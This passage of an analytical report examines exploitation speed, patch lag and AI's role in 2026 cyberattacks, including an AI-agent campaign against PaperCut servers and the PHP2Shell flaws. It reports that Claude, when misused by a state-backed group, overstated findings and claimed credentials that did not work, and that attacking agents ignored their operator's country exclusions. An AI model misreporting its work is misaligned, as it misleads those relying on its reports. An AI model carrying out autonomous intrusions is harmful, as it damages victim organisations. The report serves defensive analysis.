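| 2023 | 5 days |
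| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The figures up to 2023 are in SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* and prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*. The later figures are in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

The mean can be negative because attackers use a zero-day before its fix exists, so the time to exploit it counts as a negative number of days. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws 20 days before the fix and six flaws 20 days after it. The mean is plus four days. If they instead exploit seven flaws 20 days before the fix and three flaws 20 days after it, the mean is minus eight. It has fallen by 12 days, although attackers still take 20 days to exploit a flaw after its fix comes out.

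Part of the actual drop to five days comes from a change in the mix of exploited flaws. Zero-days rose from 62% of the exploited flaws in Mandiant's data for 2021–22 to 70% in 2023. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives this shift as one reason for the drop and faster attacks on known vulnerabilities as another.

A few extreme cases can also change a mean a lot. Mandiant excluded 15 outliers from its 2023 calculation, and prog.world reports that including them would have raised the mean to 47 days. That is higher than the 32 days for 2021–22, so the steepest fall in the series depends partly on excluding them.

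AI is unlikely to be the main reason that the mean went below zero. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organisational failures, and that breaches that year were not the direct result of AI. Attackers were also using many zero-days well before then. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). The Five Eyes intelligence partners, which include the US and UK, found that most of the flaws attackers used most often in 2023 had started as zero-days, compared with under half in 2022 (Schneier on Security, 2024, *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*).

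Better detection may also explain part of the trend, because the measured time to exploit falls when investigators spot more of the early attacks, even if attackers behave as before. Mandiant's clients were the first to notice the intrusion in 52% of its 2025 investigations, up from 43% the year before. But detection is still poor on routers and other devices at the edge of a network, which usually can't run monitoring software. Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days on such devices in 2025 is probably too low.

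Unsupported software is largely missing from these figures. Mandiant's count of zero-days excludes end-of-life products, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on a Google security forum. If the maker never releases a fix, there is no date to count from. The figures therefore cover flaws that owners could eventually patch, and are a poor guide to the risk for a hospital scanner that runs Windows XP.

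### Attacks on older flaws

Other companies measure from a different starting point and get very different numbers. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

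VulnCheck's figure of 80 days is much higher than Mandiant's minus seven partly because VulnCheck counts every flaw whose first known attack fell in the period, however old the flaw.

| Time from publication to first known attack | Flaws, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack came first, or on the same day | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1–4 years | 93 | 19% |
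| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

Almost a third of these flaws had been public for over a year before anyone saw an attack, though attackers may have used some earlier undetected. An owner therefore can't assume that an old unpatched flaw is harmless just because no one has seen it attacked. This matters a lot for legacy systems, where flaws can stay open for years.

### How long owners take to patch

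The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers the year ending in October 2025, and its patching figures come from more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes a larger dataset from the security company Qualys, with over a billion repair records. Both sets of figures concern flaws in CISA's catalogue, so attackers were already using these flaws somewhere.

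| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon: median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Verizon: share of flaws fully patched | 38% | 26% |
| Verizon: median number of flaws an organisation had to patch | 11 | 16 |
| Qualys: share of cases still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% |
| Qualys: median time from detection to repair | 9 days | 9 days |
| Qualys: total cases | 296 million | 527 million |

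A "case" in the Qualys rows is one flaw on one system, so a single flaw can produce millions of cases. This probably explains why Qualys's median is nine days and Verizon's is 43. For example, an organisation might patch most of its laptops in a week but take two months to patch its last few servers, any one of which may be enough for an attacker. Its median time per machine would be short, even though full repair took two months.

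Qualys contributed its records to Verizon's report, so the agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than it looks. Qualys also sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, and Abbasi uses the data to argue for automated repair. The organisations in such datasets have at least some way of tracking their flaws, and organisations without one may well be slower to patch them.

Based on Qualys's totals, owners closed about 216 million cases within 28 days in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025. That is an increase of 59%, but the total number of cases rose by 78%. This is the situation in the queueing models, where flaws arrive faster than the defender's capacity grows. Part of the rise may come from Qualys scanning more machines, but Verizon's median organisation also had 45% more flaws to patch.

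Verizon's figures are less encouraging about organisations' capacity to patch. Multiplying the median number of flaws by the share fully patched gives about four flaws in each year. This is a rough estimate because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that a typical organisation fully patched about as many flaws as before while the number it had to fix grew.

Verizon suggests the data may show a limit on how fast people can patch when each change needs human review and an approved time slot. Abbasi goes further, saying no gradual increase in staff or tools can close the gap. Qualys's own numbers cast doubt on a fixed limit, since owners got faster in both 2023 and 2024 and closed far more cases in 2025. However, extra capacity doesn't help much if the workload grows faster.

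### Comparing the two speeds

Mandiant's mean of minus seven days is for the first attack on a flaw anywhere in the world, while Verizon's median of 43 days is for how long an organisation takes to finish patching. The 50-day difference therefore doesn't show that a typical owner is attacked 50 days before it finishes patching. The first victim of a zero-day may be a single government ministry, and most other owners may install the fix before anyone attacks them.

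Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) studied coordinated disclosure, which an earlier yes-or-no measure of success had rated effective only 56% of the time. They looked instead at the attack traffic that would reach individual computers and found that disclosure prevented it 95% of the time. Their study came out before AI agents could run mass attacks, and such attacks may shorten the time between the first attack on a flaw and the thousandth.

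A closer comparison uses only flaws that attackers began using after a fix was available. In Mandiant's 2023 data, attackers began using 29% of these flaws within a week of their becoming public and nearly all within six months. In Qualys's 2025 data, 35% of cases were still open four weeks after the US government announced that attackers were using the flaw, and 9%, or about 47 million, looked likely to stay open indefinitely. The two datasets still cover different years and count from different starting points, but many systems almost certainly stay open well after attacks begin.

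CISA's catalogue also leaves out many attacked flaws. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers to attract attackers, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on 61 flaws that were newly known to be exploited. Only 12 of them were in CISA's catalogue. An organisation that patched everything in the catalogue on time could still be open to attack through the other 49.

### Google's study of disclosure and attacks

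Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, covers January 2025 to August 2026. It is more useful for judging AI's effect because it includes months when much stronger models were available.

The number of newly published flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws published in those eight months, compared with 127 for the whole of 2025. According to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), Google saw attacks on only about one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026.

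| Average per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Exploited as zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited after a fix was available | about 2.5 | about 7 |

The averages in the first two rows come from *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026), and the last row is the difference between them. Attacks on known vulnerabilities nearly tripled, which is bad for organisations that are slow to patch. The number of exploited flaws that Google considers high-risk rose even faster, from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months, which is about four times the monthly rate.

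The growth in attacks on known flaws could raise Mandiant's mean time to exploit, because attacks after the fix increase the mean, just as more zero-days lowered it. A higher figure in 2026 would therefore not necessarily mean that owners are safer.

Google says AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, but its evidence is stronger for finding them. Of the flaws that Google thinks AI probably discovered, 50% let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws low-risk, compared with 69% of the others. It attributes these differences largely to researchers, who tend to point AI agents at important infrastructure, so the numbers don't show that AI is inherently better at finding dangerous flaws. The numbers also leave out many AI discoveries, because the public catalogue has no standard label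 for them and cloud companies often fix flaws without publishing an entry.

Google is much more tentative about attackers. Its researchers say "it is possible" that attackers use AI to study patches and quickly turn known flaws into exploits (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The timing fits that explanation, but attackers also had far more newly published flaws to choose from in 2026, which alone could have led to more attacks. Counts of exploited flaws can't separate the two causes because they don't record which tools attackers used. Evidence from individual campaigns is more useful for telling them apart.

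A defender's discovery can hurt organisations that patch slowly. In one case from Google's data, an AI research agent made by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more followed within seven. An organisation with the median patching time in Verizon's data would have been exposed to all six groups for more than a month. Google calls attacks on AI-discovered flaws an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

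### The 1% figure

VulnCheck's July report was less alarming. Garrity had collected 1,061 flaws found with AI's help and knew of attacks on only 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws was 1.4%, so he concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to be attacked.

The comparison isn't quite fair because the 1.4% includes attacks on older flaws. It comes from dividing all 495 flaws with a first known attack in the first half of 2026 by the number of flaws published in that period, which must have been about 35,000. Many of the 495 were much older, as the earlier table shows. Only about 200 of the newly published flaws, or roughly 0.6%, came under attack within 31 days. The AI-found flaws look about twice as likely to be exploited as that, but attackers had more than 31 days to exploit some of them, and 14 cases are too few for a precise rate. VulnCheck's data don't show that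 AI-found flaws are either safer or more dangerous than others.

A low rate could mean that private reporting is working, as it could for the Glasswing flaws. If so, customers who update automatically would get the fix before most attackers had an exploit, but organisations that install it months later would benefit much less.

The rate may also be low because not enough time has passed. Only 39% of the newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data came under attack within a month of publication. If AI-found flaws follow the same pattern, most of the flaws published in June that will eventually be attacked would not yet have been attacked when Garrity counted. He accepts this possibility and warns that it is too early to know whether attacks will catch up with the growth in published flaws.

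Garrity nevertheless thinks that frontier models currently help defenders more, because software makers can use them to find flaws before attackers do. His data offer some support for this. The number of published flaws grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of exploited flaws grew by only 10%. The number of flaws attacked early held steady at about 200, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. That share would probably have risen if AI were helping attackers more than defenders in the search for new flaws.

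That lead may not last. VulnCheck's data end in June, and Google counted 22 zero-days in August, twice the monthly average for the year so far. A single month could be a fluke, but a rise like this would also appear if attackers were catching up. Checking the same 1,061 flaws again in mid-2027 would help show whether the rate was low only because attackers had not had enough time.

Even then, the 1% figure would be a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers overall. Garrity's list consists mostly of flaws that researchers publicly credited to AI, and criminals who find a flaw with AI don't announce it. The list also doesn't cover known flaws that people found by hand and attackers then exploited with AI. And each flaw counts once, whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand.

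### More fixes to install

Software makers published far more flaws in 2026, and system owners have to deal with the fixes. By late September the public catalogue had gained more than 67,000 entries for the year, and experts projected 96,000 by the end of December, according to CISA figures that Greig reports. Submissions to the US government's vulnerability database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were a third higher than a year earlier.

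Catalogue entries are only a rough guide to the number of fixes, because some flaws are never fixed and a single update can fix hundreds. Microsoft's monthly total more than tripled between April and July, but an office with identical laptops may have had almost no extra work, unless the bigger update was more likely to break something. Google found that a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, accounted for many of the new entries, so the extra work also depends on which products an organisation uses.

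For owners who have to test and install fixes separately, the effect on patch lag can be severe. Suppose a team can install 100 fixes a month and 100 arrive. If arrivals double and the team keeps working at the same pace, it falls behind by 100 a month and has 600 fixes waiting after half a year. If it installs them in order of arrival, a new fix then waits six months.

A team that knows which flaws attackers will use can avoid most of this delay for those flaws. There are probably few of them, judging by Google's figure of one in 431. CISA now advises fixing some flaws within three days, based on signs such as known attacks or exposure to the internet. The best organisations in Qualys's data patch flaws before CISA lists them. In 2025, owners patched 64 million cases before the listing, 30% more than the year before, but these early repairs fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of all cases because the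 total grew faster. To choose well, an organisation also needs an accurate list of what it owns and someone to read the warnings.

It isn't yet clear how much the 2026 increase has lengthened patch lag. Verizon's data end in October 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon gathered them before Anthropic released Claude Mythos. Owners were falling behind on patching before the number of published flaws doubled. If the median organisation's list of exploited flaws grew in line with Google's count, it would go from 16 to about 27. An organisation that still fully patched only four would finish about 15% of the list, down from 26%.

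## Incident reports: late patches, leaked flaws and devices that get no fixes

Investigators who obtain an attacker's files can sometimes learn which tools the attacker used and how far each break-in went. Three series of attacks between August and November 2026 are documented well enough to compare, and they differ in whether owners could have installed a fix. PaperCut's customers had a fix four days before the attacks started. Attackers tried to exploit two flaws in the PHP programming language before a public fix existed. Many of the refrigeration controllers that attackers hit came from a maker that had stopped updating them years earlier.

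### PaperCut: a fix that was four days old

PaperCut NG and MF are programs that manage printing, copying and scanning. Customers, many of them schools, run them on their own servers. On 27 August 2026, PaperCut released emergency patches for two flaws that together let an outsider take over the server. According to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, someone was already exploiting the flaws by then, so they were zero-days for the earliest victims.

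The large campaign came after the fix. GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers through a worldwide network of decoy systems, traced it to one attacker, probably a Russian speaker. The attacker directed hundreds of AI agents running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory and patches |
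| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker starts work on the flaws |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass attacks begin, with 11 organisations breached in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 servers breached |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker took just under four hours to go from an empty workspace to a real break-in. The mass attacks then lasted about 31 hours. In total, the agents broke into at least 440 servers in 48 countries. GreyNoise could name 395 of the affected organisations.

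An organisation that installed the fix within three days, as CISA now advises for some flaws, would have avoided this campaign. The median organisation in Verizon's data takes 43 days to fully patch an exploited flaw. The four days between the fix and the first break-in included a weekend, and 31 August was a public holiday in England, so some IT departments had only two working days to install it.

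Educational organisations owned 204 of the 440 servers, or 46%. GreyNoise thinks this mostly reflects who buys PaperCut, so it isn't evidence that the attacker was looking for schools. But the campaign fits the argument that attacks requiring little human effort reach organisations that skilled intruders used to ignore. The agents took over the whole network of one American high school within seven minutes of breaking in, and few experts would have spent a day on that target.

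Most of the break-ins went much less far.

| How far the agents got | Number | Share of 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Into the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected login credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Obtained secrets of the operating system or network | 147 | 33% |
| Gained full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

Many of the networks outside the 3% may have been just as easy to take over, so the figure is not a good measure of how well they were defended. Where the agents gained full control, they needed between five minutes and two hours 24 minutes. For some victims, days passed between the break-in and the takeover only because the attacker hadn't got round to them.

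Defences made some difference. A web filter run by the internet company Cloudflare blocked the agents in at least one case. In some of the full takeovers, the agents could spread from a PaperCut print server to the whole network only because the victim had never patched Windows flaws from 2021, and in others because the server had far more privileges than it needed.

Ticong (2026), in *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*, warns that a patched server may still need investigation, because the intruder could have copied credentials before the update. An overstretched school IT department may install the update but never investigate. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, install ransomware or sell the access.

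GreyNoise told SC Media that the agents did the overwhelming majority of the tasks on their own, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. The 26 seconds is little evidence of what AI contributed, since an ordinary script can also attack many servers at once. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers without AI. The agents probably saved the attacker more labour during the four hours of preparation, when they studied the patch and built and tested an exploit, and during the campaign, when they found and fixed a bug in their own tool.

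The attacker didn't fully control the agents. The agents had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China, South Africa and Brazil, but they still broke into nine servers in South Africa, five in Brazil and one in China. This weakens the argument that fear of governments will restrain attackers, because an attacker who wants to avoid provoking a country may provoke it anyway.

### PHP: attackers ahead of the fix

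PHP runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Both had been in the language for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found the bugs in 2024, but the developers didn't fix them then because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 Calif, a team of security researchers, used AI to help build working exploits.

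The software hadn't changed in those two years, but attacks on it had become practical. Other old projects probably have lists of bugs that someone once judged harmless, and those judgements may need revisiting. PHP's maintainers will find that hard because, as Whittaker notes, their bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same.

Calif reported the flaws privately, and the PHP Foundation spent months arranging for the largest web hosting companies to get the fix before its public release at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Some attackers learned of the flaws before the release. According to Amazon's account, quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the first attempt came on 17 October, when someone using an anonymity service tried to exploit the flaws on one of the company's decoy computers. More attempts followed in the early hours of 21 October, apparently by several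 attackers.

Amazon doesn't know how the attacker of 17 October learned of the flaws. Someone may have leaked or stolen the details, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently, which Project Zero now expects to happen more often. Whittaker still thinks the flaws largely stayed secret, because no wave of break-ins came before the fix.

Many owners hurried to update their websites, putting them into maintenance mode while they did. Security companies advised others to consider going offline until they could install the fixes. The web host DreamHost installed them across its whole network.

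Attack traffic then grew quickly, reaching millions of attempts by 22 October, according to Riley's *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (2026). Very few of the attempts are known to have worked.

| Source | Confirmed exploitation |
|---|---|
| Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity | Attacker's code ran on a decoy server, in evidence dated 24 October |
| Dream, an Israeli security company | 25 real machines in four countries, discovered on 25 October |
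| GreyNoise | Two successes on decoys on 28 October, both from one address |

The GreyNoise row comes from GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which counted 209,276 attempts in the week after the fix.

The first attempt to exploit the flaws that Amazon saw came four days before the fix, and the first confirmed success came three days after it. Amazon could not say whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real system. The time to exploit that a statistic such as Mandiant's mean uses for a given flaw can therefore differ by a week, depending on whether it counts attempts or only confirmed successes.

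In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. The low number of victims can't settle this, since a successful emergency response would also explain it. The decoys offer a better clue because GreyNoise left some vulnerable on purpose, so patching can't explain why so few attacks on those succeeded. It is unclear how many of the 209,276 attempts reached a vulnerable decoy, but the attack was evidently difficult. Tsai links to an explanation by the computer scientist Steve Bagley, who says the attack works on a dedicated test machine but is much less reliable on a busy website.

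That was lucky for owners who patch slowly. The next flaw of this kind may be easier to exploit.

### The firewalls that contained PHP

The 25 machines that Dream found were firewalls, which are meant to keep intruders out of a network. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), they were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and three belonged to a network connected to the US government. The attacker, whom Dream suspects of links to China, picked 240 suitable devices and took full control of about one in ten.

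All of them ran PHP 8.0.30. PHP's developers released ready-made updates only for version 8.2 and later, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). For versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, there were only source code corrections, which somebody had to build into a working update. OffSeq lists no fix for versions 5.4 to 7.3, which were also vulnerable.

The owner of such a firewall generally can't do this work and has to wait for the vendor, and may not even know that the device contains PHP. An organisation could have updated every website within an hour and still had a vulnerable firewall. Dream hasn't named the vendor, so it is unclear when an update became available.

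There is reasonable evidence that this attacker used AI. Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code installed on the attacker's systems, along with a hacking tool connected to DeepSeek and Kimi models. Nearly 40 scripts also had the consistent structure and comments typical of AI-written code. None of this shows how much AI contributed. The attacker built a custom exploit for one firewall product, which a skilled team might have done without AI.

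### Refrigeration controllers without updates

On the night of 11–12 October, attackers put refrigerators and freezers in French supermarkets into defrost mode. They hit roughly 700 stores, according to *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026). Some units reached about 50°C. The chief executive of Intermarché, one of at least five chains affected, put the losses at tens of millions of euros in one day.

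These figures on temperature and losses come from Novaknown's *Hackers Cooked French Supermarket Fridges Through Controllers Danfoss Stopped Patching Years Ago* (2026). It also reports that Danfoss, the Danish company that made many of the controllers, says most of its units that attackers hit belonged to two models it had stopped updating in 2016 and 2021.

Three weeks later, on 2 November, supermarkets in seven European countries reported similar problems. movetheneedle.news' *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026) lists 15 Carrefour stores in Belgium, 13 SuperValu stores in Ireland and at least 17 businesses in the Netherlands, including butchers and neighbourhood shops. A butcher near Antwerp lost meat worth an estimated €15,000. By late November the number of affected countries had risen to nine, and attackers had also hit some French blood banks,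 according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Exposed refrigeration controllers used to spoil stock across Europe* (2026).

The evidence that missing updates are to blame for all this is weaker than the headlines suggest. The FBI and CISA warned of three weaknesses in refrigeration controllers: control pages that anyone on the internet can reach, known flaws and default passwords. An update may fix a known flaw, but it usually doesn't change a default password. Attackers also hit controllers from other brands, Copeland and Dixell.

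Danfoss's statement has the same problem as the count of infected Windows 7 machines after WannaCry, because the old models may have been the most common ones on the open internet. The company also has a commercial reason to stress that its current products weren't the main ones affected. Without updates, owners couldn't fix any new flaw in the old models, but nobody has shown that the lack of updates caused most of the damage.

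There is also no good reason to blame AI. The published explanations involve exposed devices and poor passwords, and an attacker doesn't need a frontier model to use a default password. No group had claimed responsibility by mid-October, so AI may have helped in ways nobody has discovered. On present evidence, though, the attacks show how much harm old, exposed devices can allow without AI.

Some owners limited the damage without a patch. In Ireland, monitoring systems raised the alarm, and the affected stores stayed open after removing chilled and frozen products from sale. At a Dutch frozen-food warehouse, attackers changed the temperature from −20°C to −10°C before Danfoss intervened. EconoTimes' *UK Operators Remove Exposed Refrigeration Controllers After European Hacks* (2026) reports that British operators took exposed controllers off the internet and that one manufacturer, Resource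 Data Management, released a fix for its vulnerable equipment. Owners elsewhere had three weeks between the French attacks and the November ones to disconnect theirs. A large retailer could have used that time, but a butcher may not have known that the shop's fridge was on the internet.

### From disputed claims to working tools

The claim that AI agents can run most of an attack became prominent in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude's coding tool against about 30 organisations. The company said AI had carried out 80–90% of the campaign.

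PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported doubts from the security industry. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and asked why attackers were getting so much better results from the models than everyone else. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise accepted that AI speeds up the work for a tiny fraction of attackers, but thought it changed nothing fundamental. Anthropic's own report also gave reason for caution, since Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work.

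The percentage is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's full report applies it to "tactical operations", while its website applies it to the campaign as a whole. Both describe a share of the tasks, which doesn't show how much of the skill came from the AI. An agent could perform nine routine steps out of ten while a person makes the decision that determines whether the attack works.

Tentler's doubts look dated after the PaperCut campaign. Rudis's company documented the campaign, and a second security firm, Blackpoint, independently observed it and recovered files from the attacker's server. Rudis's argument that AI doesn't rewrite the rules has held up better, because the attacker used flaws that had a published fix and ordinary precautions still helped.

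Google has reported the use of AI at earlier stages of an attack. On 11 May 2026 (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*), it announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that finding the exploit may have prevented this. Google's claim is a judgement about how the exploit was developed, and there are no victims to count if the attack was prevented.

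The evidence from November is more direct. Google's researchers found a tool on an attacker's exposed server that watches popular web applications for security updates, turns the updates into exploits and launches them without human involvement (Faisal, *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, 2026). *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the tool was used in real attacks. In September, Google had said only that such use of AI was possible.

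The PaperCut attacker still had to choose a product, and started work four days after the fix. A tool that monitors updates continuously could remove most of that delay, so even patching within three days might be too slow for the applications it covers. The tool monitors popular applications, so owners of rare software may be safer from it for now, but a hospital with one obscure scanner usually runs plenty of popular software too.

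### Who was hit and who escaped

| | PaperCut | PHP flaws | Refrigeration controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a fix? | Yes, for four days before the campaign | Only after the first attempts, and only as source code for some old versions | Not for most of the Danfoss units hit, according to Danfoss |
| Main known harm | Break-ins at 395 named organisations | 25 firewalls taken over | Spoiled food at about 700 French stores, and later attacks elsewhere |
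| Evidence of AI use by attackers | Strong | Moderate | None published |

Harm isn't proportional to the number of vulnerable systems. PHP was by far the most widespread of the three but has the fewest confirmed victims, because the attack was difficult and the large hosts patched early. The attacks on refrigerators may well have cost victims the most, though they probably needed the least skill.

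Protection depended heavily on who had to act. A small business whose website ran at a large hosting company could have received the PHP fix in October without doing anything. PaperCut's NG and MF customers had to notice the advisory and install the patch themselves. Owners of old refrigeration controllers had no update to wait for and had to realise that they should disconnect the device or restrict access to it. The owner had to do more in each case than in the one before, and organisations with old equipment and few staff are the least able to do so. Relying on one host or vendor also carries a risk, since a single flaw can expose all its customers at once.

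Most of the known victims also had pages meant for administrators or staff on the open internet, and attackers used them to reach the PaperCut servers, the firewalls and many of the refrigeration controllers. Unlike a public website, these pages don't need to be reachable by strangers, so an owner who can't patch within four days, or at all, can still close off that access. This takes some work, because maintenance companies use the same connections to look after equipment remotely, and someone has to set up a safer route for them.

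### What investigators don't see

Incident reports describe successful attacks better than they measure how often attacks succeed. An early version of the PaperCut attacker's target list had 1,005 addresses, but the attacker revised the list several times, so dividing 440 by 1,005 doesn't give a reliable success rate. The reports also mostly leave out owners who had already patched and organisations that never noticed they were breached.

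Decoys, by contrast, record many failed attacks but may not behave like real systems. OffSeq's decoys, for example, could capture attempts to exploit the PHP flaws but were too simple for any to succeed.

As with the e-commerce hacker, the best evidence of AI use here came from the attackers' carelessness. Investigators found the PaperCut attacker's files and the patch-reading tool that Google described on servers the attackers had left exposed. Published reports may undercount AI use if more careful attackers hide it. But companies also choose which incidents to publicise, and an attack by hundreds of AI agents attracts more attention than a stolen password. Anthropic and Google sell AI models, and security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. These incentives could make AI look more important than it is, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

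Even complete logs would not show what would have happened without AI. Other attackers were exploiting the PaperCut flaws before the fix came out, and many more could have studied the patch. Some of the 395 organisations would probably have been breached anyway, perhaps weeks later. A school that normally patches within a fortnight may have been breached only because the agents were so fast. A slower attacker might still have breached a school that takes six months to patch, though perhaps none would have bothered.

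## Audits and surveys of old systems: why fixes arrive late or never

An old system can wait months for a fix that may take minutes to install. Somebody first has to find out which machines need the fix, get permission to change them, work out what might break, test the update and choose a time to switch the system off. AI shortens some of these steps far more than others, and it helps less when the maker has stopped issuing fixes.

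### The steps between a fix and its installation

An owner needs an inventory of its machines and the software they run to know whether a fix matters. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes checks on 72 important IT systems in UK central government. Asset management, which includes keeping this inventory, was among the poorly developed basic controls. Departments had picked the systems that their most important services depend on, so their records of less important systems may be worse.

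AI agents can help with this step by scanning a network, reading old configuration files and comparing the results with purchase records, much as the e-commerce hacker's agents searched for a large company's related systems. But they can't find machines on networks they have no access to, and some old equipment crashes when a scanner probes it.

Someone then has to take responsibility for changing the affected machine. In a hospital, the IT department may run the server that a scanner depends on, while radiologists use the scanner and an outside company maintains it. Whoever approves an update that breaks the scanner will probably get the blame, so each group has a reason to wait for the others. An AI tool can suggest who is responsible, but it can't authorize that person to act.

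Dependencies cause further delay. An old program may work with only one version of a database or operating system, so fixing one component can mean changing several others. Current AI models are probably most useful here, because they can read a lot of code quickly and rewrite the parts that an update would break. The UK's environment department, DEFRA, tried AI tools for repairing old code in a pilot with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) summarises a letter to MPs from DSIT's most senior official, Emran Mian, who said DEFRA completed nine months of work in four weeks. DEFRA's teams then continued without DSIT's help, and DSIT extended the trials to four more organisations.

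Doing nine months of work in four weeks is nearly ten times the normal pace, but the figure comes from a department that was promoting the tools. The nine months is presumably an estimate of how long the work would have taken without them. It is also unclear whether the four weeks included testing the changes and putting them into use.

Many old systems have no automated tests, so after each update staff have to check by hand that ordinary tasks still work. Models can write tests, but this requires information about what the system is supposed to do, which sometimes only its users have. Owners also have good reason to test AI-written fixes carefully, because many defending agents in the Hack The Box contest interrupted services while patching.

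Next, owners must wait for a maintenance window, a time when they can safely switch the system off. A payroll system can't stop just before payday, and a hospital's only MRI scanner may have patients booked every day. AI doesn't create more of these windows, but better testing could help owners waste fewer of them on failed updates.

Lost expertise slows all of this work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, examined two Treasury systems that are more than 50 years old. Both use COBOL and assembly code, and GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) reports that fewer and fewer people have the skills to maintain them. AI could help a lot, because models can read this code and explain to a newcomer what a program does. They are less likely to recover the reason for an odd design choice if nobody wrote it down.

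If the maker has stopped issuing fixes, the owner has nothing to install. AI could in principle write a fix, but the owner often has no source code to give it, and altering a medical device without the maker's involvement could invalidate the device's safety approval.

The table shows how these steps might add up for an organisation that takes 60 days to install a fix. The numbers are invented, but they reflect which steps AI seems most likely to shorten.

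| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the affected machines | 8 | 2 |
| Get someone to approve the change | 7 | 6 |
| Work out what will break and repair it | 15 | 3 |
| Test the update | 15 | 8 |
| Wait for a maintenance window | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 34 |

AI nearly halves the delay in this example, to 34 days. But if it also cuts the average time to exploit from 60 days to six, as in the earlier race between exploit and patch, attackers exploit the flaw before it is patched 85% of the time instead of 50%. Approval and the maintenance window take 21 of the 34 days, so a faster model would make little difference. The organisation would gain more from changing its rules on who can approve an urgent update and when.

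### Equifax

Equifax, the American credit agency, failed at several of these steps in 2017. Its web portal for disputing errors in credit records was built with Apache Struts, an open-source toolkit for web applications. The developers of Struts disclosed a critical flaw in it on 7 March, according to IT World Canada's *Congress report*. The later events in the table come from GAO's *Data Protection* (2018).

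| Date in 2017 | Event |
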